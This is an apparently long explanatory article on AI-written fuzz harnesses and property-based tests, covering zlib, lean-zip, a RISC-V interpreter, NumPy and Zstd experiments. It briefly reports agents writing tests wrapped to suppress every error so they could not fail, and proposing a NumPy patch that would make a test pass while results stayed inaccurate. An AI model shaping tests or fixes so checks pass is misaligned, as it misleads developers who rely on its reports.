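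One of the two remedies Amusuo and colleagues tried was an agent that analyzes how the rest of the project calls a function and writes rules for the harness to follow. The share of harnesses that followed all the rules rose from 39% to 63%, but the number of crashes fell by only 5%. The team examined 20 of the remaining crashes and found that 16 had happened in functions the agent hadn't analyzed.

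The other remedy was an agent that takes a crash already blamed on the library and judges whether a user could trigger it. It dismissed 61% of 2,785 such crashes, which would save maintainers a great deal of time if the dismissals were right, but only ten of the 20 analyses the team reviewed were reliable. In a separate test on 200 crashes, the agent reached the same verdict three times in a row for only 68%. In one case, it first called a crash possible because a user could set a certain value to zero, then called it impossible because it assumed no user would do that.

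For safety-critical software, wrongly dismissing a crash is worse than reporting a false one, because it hides a real bug that nobody will look at again. A dismissal can also be correct for one program that uses the library but not for others. In one of the paper's examples, a function read the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer had at least two. The agent dismissed the crash because the project's own command-line tool checks the size first, but another program that called the function without this check could still crash.

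*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes QuartetFuzz, a system that checks the harness before fuzzing starts. The harness must have no bugs of its own, follow the library's rules for calling its functions, use the library's public functions rather than bypass them, and reach code where a memory error is possible. The agent that wrote the harness picks the rules it has most likely broken and writes inputs meant to expose each mistake. Of the 42 bug reports QuartetFuzz sent to 23 projects, maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected two. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which counts the 11 reports without a verdict as real bugs. Among the 31 with a verdict, the rate is 6.5%, still far below those of the other systems.

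When Sheng and colleagues asked 50 projects about working together on AI-written harnesses, 58% never replied and 10% refused. The main concern was false reports. Earlier automated tools had sent many of them, with crash logs that looked genuine, so somebody had to investigate each one before finding that the fault was in the harness.

### Harnesses that give false confidence

A wrong harness, like the one for the split function that never let n be 0, can also hide real bugs. People write harnesses like this too. Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to audit 586 handwritten harnesses already running on OSS-Fuzz, and reported 53 violations of their principles. Maintainers have confirmed 45. Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs in the libraries, including a memory error in OpenSSL that had been there for more than 25 years.

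A correct harness can become a bad one when its project changes. Görz and colleagues followed 9,609 versions of harnesses in 342 C and C++ projects between 2016 and 2024. On average, coverage hardly fell after a harness's last update, but about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months, and that proportion grew with time.

From the end of 2022 until early 2024, most fuzzing of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was ineffective because some of the harnesses needed OpenSSL, which no longer compiled in the fuzzing setup. The other harnesses kept running, so the build didn't stop and the developers didn't notice. If every harness had failed, OSS-Fuzz would have reported an error.

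Coverage can also be high when the fuzzing is useless. Görz and colleagues describe a hypothetical project whose sample inputs reach 80% of the code, but which rejects any file with a wrong checksum. Almost every change the fuzzer makes to a sample breaks the checksum, so the program rejects the changed file. Reported coverage is still 80%, all of it from the original samples. The study also found that updating a harness had almost no immediate effect on average coverage, but was followed by a burst of newly found bugs.

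These are mostly mature projects that people maintained before coding agents were common, so their harnesses may have lasted longer than they would in AI-written code. Coverage declined slightly on average after about 75,000 changed lines, which the mostly Lean project in Kim's keynote would reach in about a week. But Görz and colleagues found that the number of changed lines mattered less than what the changes did. A stricter check on incoming data could stop a harness from reaching most of the program, while thousands of other changed lines made no difference.

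Years of continuous fuzzing can leave many bugs behind. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reports that Zeek, a program that monitors networks for attacks, published 74 security advisories within a few months in 2026, although it already had OSS-Fuzz, sanitizers and compulsory code review. The project had started scanning its code with OpenAI's models that spring, but the advisories came from several initiatives, and not all of them came from AI.

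### New harnesses for zlib

Two very different compression libraries show what AI-written harnesses can find: zlib, which people wrote and which has been widely used for decades, and lean-zip, which AI agents wrote in 2026 along with a computer-checked proof that it works.

OSS-Fuzz already had a harness for zlib, and human auditors had recently examined the library. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2026) lists five vulnerabilities and five recommendations for making zlib harder to attack. A few months later, in a joint project with OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits gave zlib to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that OpenAI releases only to trusted defenders. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the joint project found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in its first week.

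Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes how the model set up a fuzzing campaign for the zlib library. The firm told the model which class of bugs to look for, but not how to find them. The model chose fuzzing over reading the code again because zlib had already been heavily reviewed. It compiled zlib with sanitizers and wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, including some of the extra tools that come with the library. It used edge cases from zlib's existing tests as sample inputs. It also compiled versions of zlib with unusual options switched on, to reach code that the standard version leaves out. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks to do this work.

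The existing harness passed random data to zlib's functions for reading and writing compressed files. The most productive new harness created situations that arise only when the operating system temporarily can't take more data. This put the library in a valid state that random data alone would never have produced. The whole-dollar generator for the split function had the same limitation, which no number of extra runs would have overcome.

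The model also had to decide which crashes to report. Early on it caused a real crash, but only by setting up zlib in a way that a real program almost certainly never would. It recorded the crash as unreachable and went on to find several more serious problems. Trail of Bits credits this to strict rules about what counted as a reportable bug, and expects that the model would have produced a great many false reports without them.

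The evidence is limited. The firm's July 2026 account gave neither a bug count nor a false-positive rate, because the bugs were still confidential while the maintainers worked on fixes. The firm was also describing its own partner's product. But zlib certainly still contained serious errors. Debian's *CVE-2026-85091* records a memory error in the functions that write compressed files, present in every version from 1.2.11 to 1.3.2. The entry doesn't credit this campaign or any other.

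### What lean-zip's proof covers

Lean is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a tool that checks mathematical proofs step by step. An author can write a program in Lean and try to prove a theorem about it, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. Ten AI agents used it to build lean-zip, a version of zlib with proofs. In the March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, said the result had been proved for every possible input rather than tested.

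The theorem itself is more modest. As de Moura showed it in the slides for another talk in May, it covers any array of bytes x shorter than 1 gigabyte (2^30 bytes) and any compression level k, and states that

decompress(compress(x, k)) = x

This is a *round-trip property*, meaning that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data exactly. A property-based test could check this property on a million random arrays, but the proof covers every array up to the size limit, including those a random generator would miss.

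The theorem doesn't cover arrays of 1 gigabyte or more. It also applies only to compressed data that lean-zip made itself, so it doesn't determine what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged or malicious file, and nearly all the files a fuzzer generates are of this kind. The theorem doesn't limit how much time or memory the program uses. It would hold even for a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged, since the data would survive the round trip. Other proofs in lean-zip deal with the compression format, but they don't cover the code that opens ZIP archives, and all of them assume that Lean itself runs programs correctly.

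### 105 million runs against a proved program

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports what a Claude agent found when it fuzzed lean-zip in the spring of 2026. The blogger first deleted all the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code had a proof. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering compression, two kinds of decompression and three kinds of archive. It used sanitizers, and it added 48 files of its own modeled on past vulnerabilities in zlib.

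In 105.8 million executions, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on to manage memory and files. It was a *heap overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. When a program asked for an enormous buffer, the size calculation overflowed and produced a tiny number, so the runtime reserved far too little space for the data. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

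The other was a denial-of-service bug, which let an attacker stop the program from working. The code that opens archives used the file sizes written in the archive without checking them, so a small archive that listed a false size could make it try to allocate more memory than the computer had. The standard `unzip` program checks the sizes first. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's archive code.

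kirancodes.me compares this to CompCert, where Csmith found bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimizer. The comparison is fair as far as the location of the bugs goes, but Csmith checked the programs' output, while the lean-zip campaign looked for crashes, hangs and memory errors. If lean-zip had returned the wrong data without crashing, the fuzzers would have missed it. The evidence that it doesn't do so comes from the theorem, and the 105 million runs add almost nothing to it.

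It's also unclear whether the proofs explain the lack of memory errors. The archive code in lean-zip had no proofs, and the agent found no memory errors there either, apart from the one in the runtime underneath it. Both parts are written in Lean, which normally prevents a program from reading or writing outside an array, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about the program. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system.

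The two campaigns don't show that AI-written code is safer than human-written code. They used different models with different instructions, and Trail of Bits has published no number to compare with lean-zip's. The fuzzers passed files to lean-zip through a command-line program, so they didn't recreate the operating-system conditions that were so productive for finding bugs in zlib. Lean-zip's language and proofs also set it apart from ordinary AI-written code.

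### A processor simulator with a proved core

Researchers have also fuzzed an AI-written program built with Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant that CompCert's developers used. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 build an interpreter for RISC-V, an open design for processors. The interpreter carries out a program's instructions in software, as a processor would in hardware. The agent worked from the text of the RISC-V manual and wrote the code, theorems and proofs for 47 instructions in under 30 minutes, without human help. A tool then translated the 1,859 lines of Rocq into 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent wrote another 88 lines directly in C++ to handle input and output.

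One of the instructions, JALR, jumps to an address held in a register (one of the processor's 32 small storage slots) and saves the return address in a register. The agent proved that the saved address is the current one plus 4, that the jump goes to the right place, and that nothing else in the machine changes. Code that saved the return address before reading the destination would work unless the instruction used the same register for both, in which case the return address would overwrite the destination. With registers chosen at random, this happens about once in 33 tries. A proof has to cover every case, including this one.

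Fang and Xiong ran the finished interpreter on the 265 tests that the model had written for it, and it passed them all. They then fuzzed it for 12 hours with AFL++, the coverage-guided fuzzer that the Claude agent had used on lean-zip. The fuzzer ran 98.2 million inputs and found no crashes or hangs.

A fuzzer would probably have tried the bad JALR case many times, but a jump to the wrong address doesn't necessarily crash an interpreter, so a crash detector could have missed it every time. The fuzzing mainly tested what the proofs didn't cover, the 88 lines of C++ and the translation from Rocq. The translation is a reasonable concern because whole numbers in Rocq have no upper limit, while the C++ version stores them in 64 bits. A number too large for 64 bits would be wrong in the program even though it was right in the proof. The agent proved that certain values stay within 32 bits, but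 Fang and Xiong had to assume that the translation tool is correct.

They also say that a program cannot pass verification while violating its specification. This is true, but the same model wrote the specification, and no human reviewed it. If the model misread the manual, it could have proved that the interpreter does the wrong thing, then written tests that expect the wrong thing too. Differential testing against an established RISC-V simulator would be a good way to catch such a mistake, because its developers read the manual independently.

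## Property tests written by AI agents

To detect wrong results, someone has to think of a property that correct results should satisfy. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) say that property-based testing is less popular than ordinary tests with hand-picked inputs because properties are hard to think of. A language model can do much of this work, because most programs come with clues about what they should do.

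### Where properties come from

Documentation often states properties. If it says that a function returns a sorted list, a test can check the order of the output. Type annotations, which declare what kind of value a function takes and returns, give weaker properties. Two functions that undo each other, such as saving and loading a file, have a round-trip property like lean-zip's. If a function has a slow but simple version, differential testing can compare the outputs of the two. Sometimes a test can compare two outputs of the same function even if the right value of each is unknown. For example, sin(π − x) equals sin(x) for every x.

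*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) measured which kinds of property catch the most planted bugs. The study covered 426 programs that use Hypothesis, Python's most popular library for property-based testing. A programmer tells Hypothesis what inputs to generate, such as lists of whole numbers, and writes the property as a short function. Hypothesis runs the function on 100 inputs by default and simplifies any input that makes it fail.

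In mutation testing on 40 projects, the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many planted bugs as the average unit test. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked whether a collection contained an item, or checked types were over 19 times more effective than the other kinds. A type check can still miss a bug. The broken split function passes one because [33, 33, 33] is a list of whole numbers. Exception and type tests may have done well because many planted bugs are crude enough to make a function crash or return the wrong kind of value.

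Of the bugs the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. Running a test longer therefore adds fairly little unless its generator can produce new kinds of input.

### An agent that questions its own failures

Early attempts to have language models write property tests had poor results. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, 2023) had models write tests from the documentation of 40 functions in ten Python libraries. They scored each test by altering a function's output to break a property, then checking whether the test failed. According to Maaz and colleagues' summary, only 41% of the best model's tests ran without an error and passed on the real library, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

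Unlike those models, which never ran their tests, the agent that Maaz and colleagues built runs its tests and corrects the ones that turn out to be wrong. The agent is a prompt of about 290 lines for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Given the name of a Python module, it reads the code, the documentation and other code that calls the module, then proposes properties. The prompt instructs the agent not to propose properties that merely seem true, so each one needs support from the documentation, the comments or the way callers use the function. The callers also show which inputs are legitimate.

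The agent writes and runs Hypothesis tests for the few most promising properties. If a generator can't produce every valid input without also producing some invalid ones, the prompt tells the agent to leave out some valid inputs, on the grounds that "90% is good enough". This reduces false positives but misses some bugs.

When a test fails, the agent checks whether the same input fails every time, whether anyone would realistically use such an input, and whether the code or its documentation promises the property at all. If the failure looks like a false positive, the agent changes the test and runs it again. It also has to examine tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a run in which the agent realized that it had wrapped a passing test in code that caught every error, including the one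 that signals a failed check. Without the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug. If the agent concludes that a bug is real, it writes a report containing the test, the shrunken input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, where possible, a patch.

Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, 30 they chose themselves and 70 they drew at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent tested 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, at $5.56 each. An AI model then ranked the reports, and two of the authors judged a random 50 from the top 80%. They decided that 28 (56%) described valid bugs, including 16 (32%) worth sending to the maintainers. Before discussing their verdicts, the two had agreed only moderately better than chance, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even a careful reader can find it hard to tell whether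 one of these reports describes a bug.

The ranking helped, as 18 of the 21 reports with a perfect score on an improved version of it were valid and 17 were worth sending. Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug, but this excludes the work of sorting valid reports from invalid ones. For a later batch, they hired three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug, so reviewing the bugs almost certainly cost more than finding them.

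They reported five particularly interesting bugs themselves. Maintainers merged patches for three, and a fourth patch was awaiting a decision at publication. One of the bugs, in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services, resembles the lost cent. A function meant to divide a dictionary (a table of keys and values) into chunks returned the first chunk every time, so recombining the chunks didn't reproduce the original.

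The fifth report was a false positive. The library python-dateutil calculates the date of Easter, and the agent tested that this is always a Sunday. For the year 2480, the function gave a Friday when set to use the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function returns a Julian date and the test had looked up its weekday in the modern calendar. The agent's proposed patch would have raised an error for these correct dates. The test printed in the agent's report also suppressed every exception, including those from failed checks, so it could not have failed.

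### A negative number from NumPy

NumPy is the standard Python library for numerical work. One of its functions draws random samples from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. The agent knew this and wrote a test which, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
@given(floats(1e8, 1e15), floats(0.1, 10))
def test_never_negative(mean, scale):
    samples = wald(mean, scale, size=1000)
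    assert min(samples) >= 0
```

The first line has Hypothesis pick a mean between 100 million and a million billion, and a scale between 0.1 and 10. The rest of the test draws 1,000 samples and fails if any is negative. The test failed, and Hypothesis shrank the input to a mean of exactly 100 million and a scale of about 1.1. The generator couldn't produce a smaller mean, so the test doesn't show the smallest mean that leads to negative samples.

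Maaz and colleagues traced the negative samples to *catastrophic cancellation*, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The main step of a standard method for drawing Wald samples shows how this happens. The method draws a random number z from the bell curve, sets y = mean · z², and calculates

x = mean + (mean / (2 · scale)) · (y − √(y² + 4 · scale · y))

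With a mean of 100 million, a scale of 1 and z = 1, y is 100 million and the square root is about 100,000,001.99999998. The difference in the last bracket is −1.99999998. Multiplying it by 50 million gives −99,999,999, and adding the mean leaves x = 1. The result therefore depends on the last digits of the square root. 64-bit floating-point numbers of this size are about 0.000000015 apart, and multiplying one such step by 50 million changes x by about 0.75. When z is near 2, the correct x is about 0.25 but one step changes it by about 3, so a square root that is one step too high makes the sample negative.

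The agent found the bug but suggested a bad repair, replacing negative samples with zero or drawing them again. Its test would then have passed because it allows zero, even though Wald samples must be positive. The repair would also have left the positive samples as inaccurate as before. NumPy merged a patch from Maaz and colleagues that uses a more stable formula, with a relative error nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller. The agent's patch would have failed a test of a stronger property, such as agreement with a slow high-precision calculation.

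### Databases, compilers and a job scheduler

A test can call a Python function directly, but to test a database or a compiler, an agent must write valid queries or programs and know what they should produce. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had AI write property tests for ten programs, two from each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, compilers, system software and the engines that serve language models. For the databases, compilers and system software, they supplied a small piece of code that ran the program and returned its output, and the AI wrote the generators and properties.

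Using Claude Opus 5, Maaz and colleagues' agent reached more branches than Proptest-AI in seven of ten programs. Proptest-AI works only from documentation and doesn't run its tests. Most of the failures from both tools were false positives. In samples of 30 failures from each tool, nine of the agent's were real bugs, compared with four of Proptest-AI's. These numbers are too small to establish a difference.

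Naziri and colleagues then used the agent to look for bugs in 742 features of the ten programs. An AI model filtered the failures, and the researchers read every candidate before reporting it. Of the 180 reports they filed, 44 duplicated bugs that other people had reported independently after the training cutoff of the model that found them. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23 of those. They rejected three, and 68 were still waiting for an answer. Many of the agent's raw failures were false, so the low number of rejections reflects the filtering as much as the agent.

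Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, unhandled errors or hangs. The rest produced wrong results. For example, the agent compared a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB with Python's version. Given an empty string, ArangoDB's function returned a null value instead of an empty string. ArangoDB's developers merged a fix the next day.

Another bug was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday column means every second day starting from Sunday, which leaves out Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the behavior described in the manual and compared its output with that of cronie's tool for listing upcoming jobs. For a period that began on a Sunday, the tool also listed a job at midnight on Monday.

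An AI model classified 500 tests by where the tested property was stated, and put 78% under documentation and 14% under code. Some documented behavior is still hard to test because the program doesn't reveal it. For example, cronie doesn't show whether it parsed a line as a setting or as a job. The agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, followed by the line in question. Cronie reported an error if it parsed that line as another setting.

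Specialized fuzzers covered more of the compilers and PostgreSQL than the agent's tests did. In 12-hour runs, the agent's tests covered 73% to 79% as many branches of GCC and Clang as MetaMut, a compiler fuzzer, and 85% as many branches of PostgreSQL as SQLancer, a database tester. The fuzzers had an advantage because they exercised whole programs, while the agent's tests dealt with 30 features of each. MetaMut also caused 23 compiler crashes, and the agent's tests caused four different ones. On the deep learning library PyTorch, where every tool tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests covered more than either specialized fuzzer. Naziri and colleagues suggest having specialized fuzzers check properties that a language model takes from the documentation.

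### Bugs with known answers

Testing agents on real software doesn't show how many bugs they missed, so Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench* and divided them into 100 problems. Each bug made a library contradict its documentation, went undetected by the library's own tests, and almost never appeared with generic random inputs. The agents wrote their tests from the documentation. A test counted as finding a bug only if it failed on the faulty library and passed when that bug alone was removed.

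Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most bugs (83.4%), the newer Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, and the weakest found 42.1%. Jing and colleagues had dropped or redesigned problems that both Sonnet 4.6 and another model solved completely on the first try, so the set is harder than an unfiltered one. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later reported 88% and 85% for two agents running Claude Opus 5, though under somewhat different conditions.

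Opus 4.8 needed instructions to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation. When asked only for a failing test, it usually stopped after one bug and found 39.3% of the bugs.

In a sample of the bugs that property tests missed, 31% went undetected because the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered them, and another 31% because the generator's range was too narrow. The whole-dollar generator had the same two faults, and the advice to leave out awkward inputs to avoid false positives probably makes both more likely.

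Ordinary tests can catch some faults that property tests miss. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had Claude write both kinds of test for 16 faulty reference solutions from a set of small programming exercises. Each kind caught 11 of the 16, and together they caught 13.

### When the code is the only specification

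An agent that bases its properties on the code may treat the code's mistakes as requirements. The broken split function gives everyone the same amount, so an agent reading it might propose that all shares must be equal. The function passes that test on every input. If someone repairs it to return 34, 33 and 33, the test fails and the repair looks like a bug. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, hid the code from their AI testers because a tester that sees buggy code tends to treat the bug as intended. An agent testing code it has just written may also have misread the request, which is the same risk as with the RISC-V interpreter's specification.

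Documentation offers some protection, but only if it accurately describes what the author intended. Old, widely used libraries usually have documentation that people have read and argued about. An agent that writes a new program typically writes the comments too, so the comments may contain the same mistakes as the code.

In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, a Google team (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) had an agent write down what each function requires and guarantees before writing any tests. The tests themselves were ordinary, but the written guarantees serve as properties. The team tried this on 90 past bugs from Google's production software. With five runs per bug, the agent caught 63.2% of them, 9.8 percentage points more than an agent that went straight to writing tests. The tests caught a bug 54.9% of the time when the written description included the rule the bug had broken,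 and 19.4% of the time when it didn't.

The agent read the repaired code, and Tufano and colleagues then ran its tests on the old, buggy version. The experiment shows that such tests can stop a known bug from coming back. It doesn't answer the objection, because in ordinary use the agent would read the buggy version and might well write the bug into its description.

### Properties from requirements

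The obvious remedy is to take the properties from a statement of what the program should do, written before the code, such as a product's requirements or a published standard like those carmakers share with their suppliers. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, does this as part of its normal workflow. *Does your code match your spec?*, the vendor's own account of the tool, uses a simulated traffic light as its example. One requirement is that no two directions may be green at the same time. Kiro turns this into a property that must hold after any sequence of operations, then writes a Hypothesis test and a generator of light changes and emergency-mode switches. When a test fails and the cause isn't clear, the developer decides whether to correct the code, the requirement or the test.

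The traffic light is a simple example, but its requirement is a real safety rule. The requirement is a weak property on its own, because a light that stayed red in every direction forever would pass. The test's value also depends on the inputs the generator produces. Kiro's post prints three sample inputs, and none of them includes an instruction to turn a light green. Other inputs in the run may well include one, but a developer couldn't tell from the property alone. Kiro's agent also drafts the requirements, so the method depends on a person reading them carefully. The post gives no figures for the bugs these tests catch or miss.

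Haeri and Ghelichi of TD Bank asked Claude models to write small Python functions from short requests that left some edge cases unstated. Of the 48 drafts, 30 were wrong. An AI tester given the same requests and a reminder to try edge cases caught 18 of the 30. Writing property-based tests from the requests raised this to 28, but two of the 15 sets of tests rejected a correct program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the full specification allows. A tester given an explicit list of rules caught all 30 with ordinary tests and invented no rules of its own.

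The advantage shrinks if the rules are incomplete. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only six of the 30. When they presented the full rules as a paragraph instead of a list, the tests missed three, all in a function that splits money. The tester had the relevant rule but didn't pick an input that broke it. The models that wrote the code weren't given the rules, and giving them the rules might remove some of the benefit.

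Shukla and colleagues compared code and requirements as sources of properties, using 25 complete applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. One testing agent, adapted from an agent by Maaz and colleagues, read only the code. The other wrote its first properties from the requirements before reading the code, then used the code to look for inputs likely to violate them.

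| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Candidate bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Found by this agent alone | 56 | 43 |

The two agents found 169 distinct candidates in total, but only 70 were found by both. They are called candidates because Claude Opus 5, the model behind both agents, classified which failures were real. People checked 25 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them, which is encouraging, but the rest could still include a fair number of errors.

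In a Discord-style chat application, the code-only agent suggested a wrong fix because it did not have the requirements. These said that a member with permission to remove others may remove anyone of equal or lower rank. The code implemented this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the button and once to carry out the removal, and the two copies disagreed about members of equal rank. Both agents noticed the disagreement, but the code-only agent could not tell which copy was right, and its suggested patch changed the correct copy to match the wrong one. Its own test would have passed after that patch, even though both copies would have been wrong.

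Requirements also helped find bugs in undocumented code. In an application like GitHub, when two people saved changes at the same moment, both could receive confirmation even though one change was missing from the history. The code-only agent tested for such collisions only where code comments mentioned them, and the faulty function had no comments.

The bugs that only the code-only agent found were mostly of a different kind, and nearly half involved malformed or out-of-range input. In an online shop, for example, leaving the quantity field empty put one item in the cart. Few requirements documents specify what should happen when a field is empty, and an agent can find this bug only by reading the line of code that converts an empty value to 1. In a separate trial, an agent that derived properties only from the requirements found fewer candidates than one that derived them only from the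 code.

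## Generated testing by experts and by unguided coding agents

The agent that found bugs across Python's libraries followed detailed instructions from people who knew property-based testing well. A developer in a hurry is more likely to type "write tests" or "fuzz this" and leave the rest to the agent. Whether that is enough depends on how much the success of generated testing relies on the skill of whoever chooses the inputs and checks.

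### A chip designer with no routine code review

Centaur designed x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, in competition with Intel and AMD. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes how the company worked until he left in 2013. Its engineers didn't review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. Instead, roughly 1,000 machines generated and ran tests around the clock for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

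About 80% of Centaur's machines ran new tests. The rest reran tests that had once exposed a bug, all of which Centaur kept permanently. Running all the kept tests took three months, so designers ran a ten-minute selection before committing a change. One or two engineers reviewed the new failures, discarded false positives and fixed the generators that had produced them. Most software teams run one fixed set of tests on every change. Luu considers this a waste of computing time, because a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times.

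Centaur's engineers once read all the code as an experiment. Luu recalls that they found only a few bugs, though he concedes that people who rarely review code may not be very good at it.

Luu wrote this account more than a decade after leaving Centaur, and it includes no bug records. Centaur also had advantages that most software teams lack. By Luu's estimate, it put 55% of its engineering effort into testing, and testing there was a career with the same standing as design. It also had an unusually clear oracle, because its x86 chips had to run existing programs the way Intel's do. Luu says the method works beyond hardware, and that he has since tried it successfully on every kind of software that people told him it wouldn't work for.

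AI models don't apply expertise like Centaur's unless prompted. In Luu's experience, a fuzzer written by a model finds real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes, but it omits basic cases that a person would include even when writing a fuzzer in a hurry. The models are bad at working out how to vary the inputs.

### Thirty sets of instructions

In September 2026 Luu tested whether naming a technique in the prompt would help coding agents. The agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a Rust implementation of Zstandard (Zstd), a widely used compression format. They worked from the format's published specification and never saw the tests used to score them. Of the 26 versions of the prompt, one had no extra instruction, and the others added a line such as "Use property-based testing" or named a tool. Four further conditions gave the agent a *skill*, a file of longer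 written advice. Luu ran each of the 30 conditions 160 times, with half the runs at a higher effort setting, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

No condition did far better than the rest, and the prompt with no extra instruction ranked above 21 of the other 29. One of the eight that beat it was "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke. He found no difference in how the agents given that prompt behaved and attributed their slightly higher score to chance. If chance can move a condition that far, the exact order of the 30 means little. The high scores for property-based testing may not be due to chance, however. The agents told to use it all picked the Rust library Proptest, which was also tested as a separate condition, and both conditions scored well above average.

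The agents' behavior is more informative than their ranking. They mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the technique. In 63 of the 160 runs where agents were told to use QuickCheck, another library for property-based testing, they checked only one property. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely planted any bugs. Those given Verus, a tool for proving Rust code correct, proved facts about arithmetic rather than about their code, and one proof's conclusion only restated its assumptions.

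The ready-made skills didn't help either. Agents influenced by one skill, from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, had below-average results. Overall, the skill seemed to do almost as well as no advice, but Luu noticed that seven of the agents had never opened its file, and all seven had passed every hidden test.

### Why the tests missed the bugs

Agents told to fuzz relied heavily on random bytes. A Zstd file starts with a fixed four-byte marker, which random bytes almost never match, so most of the decompressor's code never ran. Agents also made random changes to valid files, but these mostly reached other code that rejects bad input. Only 10 of the 160 runs generated structured inputs, and about half of those runs found real bugs, including some that were far from obvious.

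One bug that many agents wrote shows why structure matters. The first line below is correct and the second is the faulty version:

```
count = byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
count = byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The formula gives the number of copying instructions in a block of compressed data when that number is large. `byte2 << 8` multiplies the second byte by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. The vertical bar combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying, so it matches addition only when the numbers have no 1 in the same position. When both bytes are 0, both lines give 32,512, so a test of the smallest count the formula can give passes. When `byte2` is 1 and `byte1` is 0, the correct count is 32,768, but the faulty line still gives 32,512.

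The faulty line is wrong for 254 of the 256 values of `byte2`, so a generator that picked the two bytes at random would expose it almost immediately. But a test of the whole decompressor needs a valid block with at least 32,768 instructions, which neither random bytes nor a typical handwritten example will contain. Some agents used a solver to prove properties of this calculation and still wrote the wrong line.

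Zstd also writes certain bits in one order and reads them back in the opposite order, and agents often forgot the reversal. A program with this bug still passes if the test data reads the same in both directions, as 1001 does. One agent listed the bit order as a risk, worked out the expected result separately and audited its code, but then tested it with a palindrome. Other agents had to handle data split into four streams, with a table giving the length of each. They tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would have passed.

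The agent that chose the palindrome was following a skill that Luu had written himself in a couple of minutes. The skill tells agents to list likely mistakes before writing the code, and to pick lopsided examples for which each mistake would give a different result. It scored highest of the 30 conditions, even though agents ignored parts of it.

Differential testing ranked third from the bottom. In 135 of the 160 runs, the agent did something that could count as differential testing, but no agent built two complete implementations to compare. When agents wrote a small piece of the program twice, both versions tended to be the same and contain the same bug.

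The experiment has serious limits. Luu worked alone, used one model on one main task, and published few details of the set-up. He had agents build the set-up from short prompts, and a couple of striking early results disappeared once he corrected the agents' errors. Zstd is also unusual in having a precise specification and so much bit-level arithmetic.

In PBT-Bench, Opus 4.8 found far more of the planted bugs when given fuller instructions, which seems to show the opposite. But those agents only had to find bugs in somebody else's code, and their instructions said what to cover. In Luu's experiment, the agents were testing code they had just written, and most of them got only a name. Luu himself finds that adding a few sentences after seeing what an agent has done often corrects its approach.

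### Independent programs with the same mistake

Long before coding agents existed, software engineers knew that two programs can share a bug. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the finished system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on one in a million.

In the 1980s, safety-critical systems were already running two different programs and comparing their results. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps (movable surfaces on the wings) and disconnected the system if the results differed. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when its two programs gave different results.

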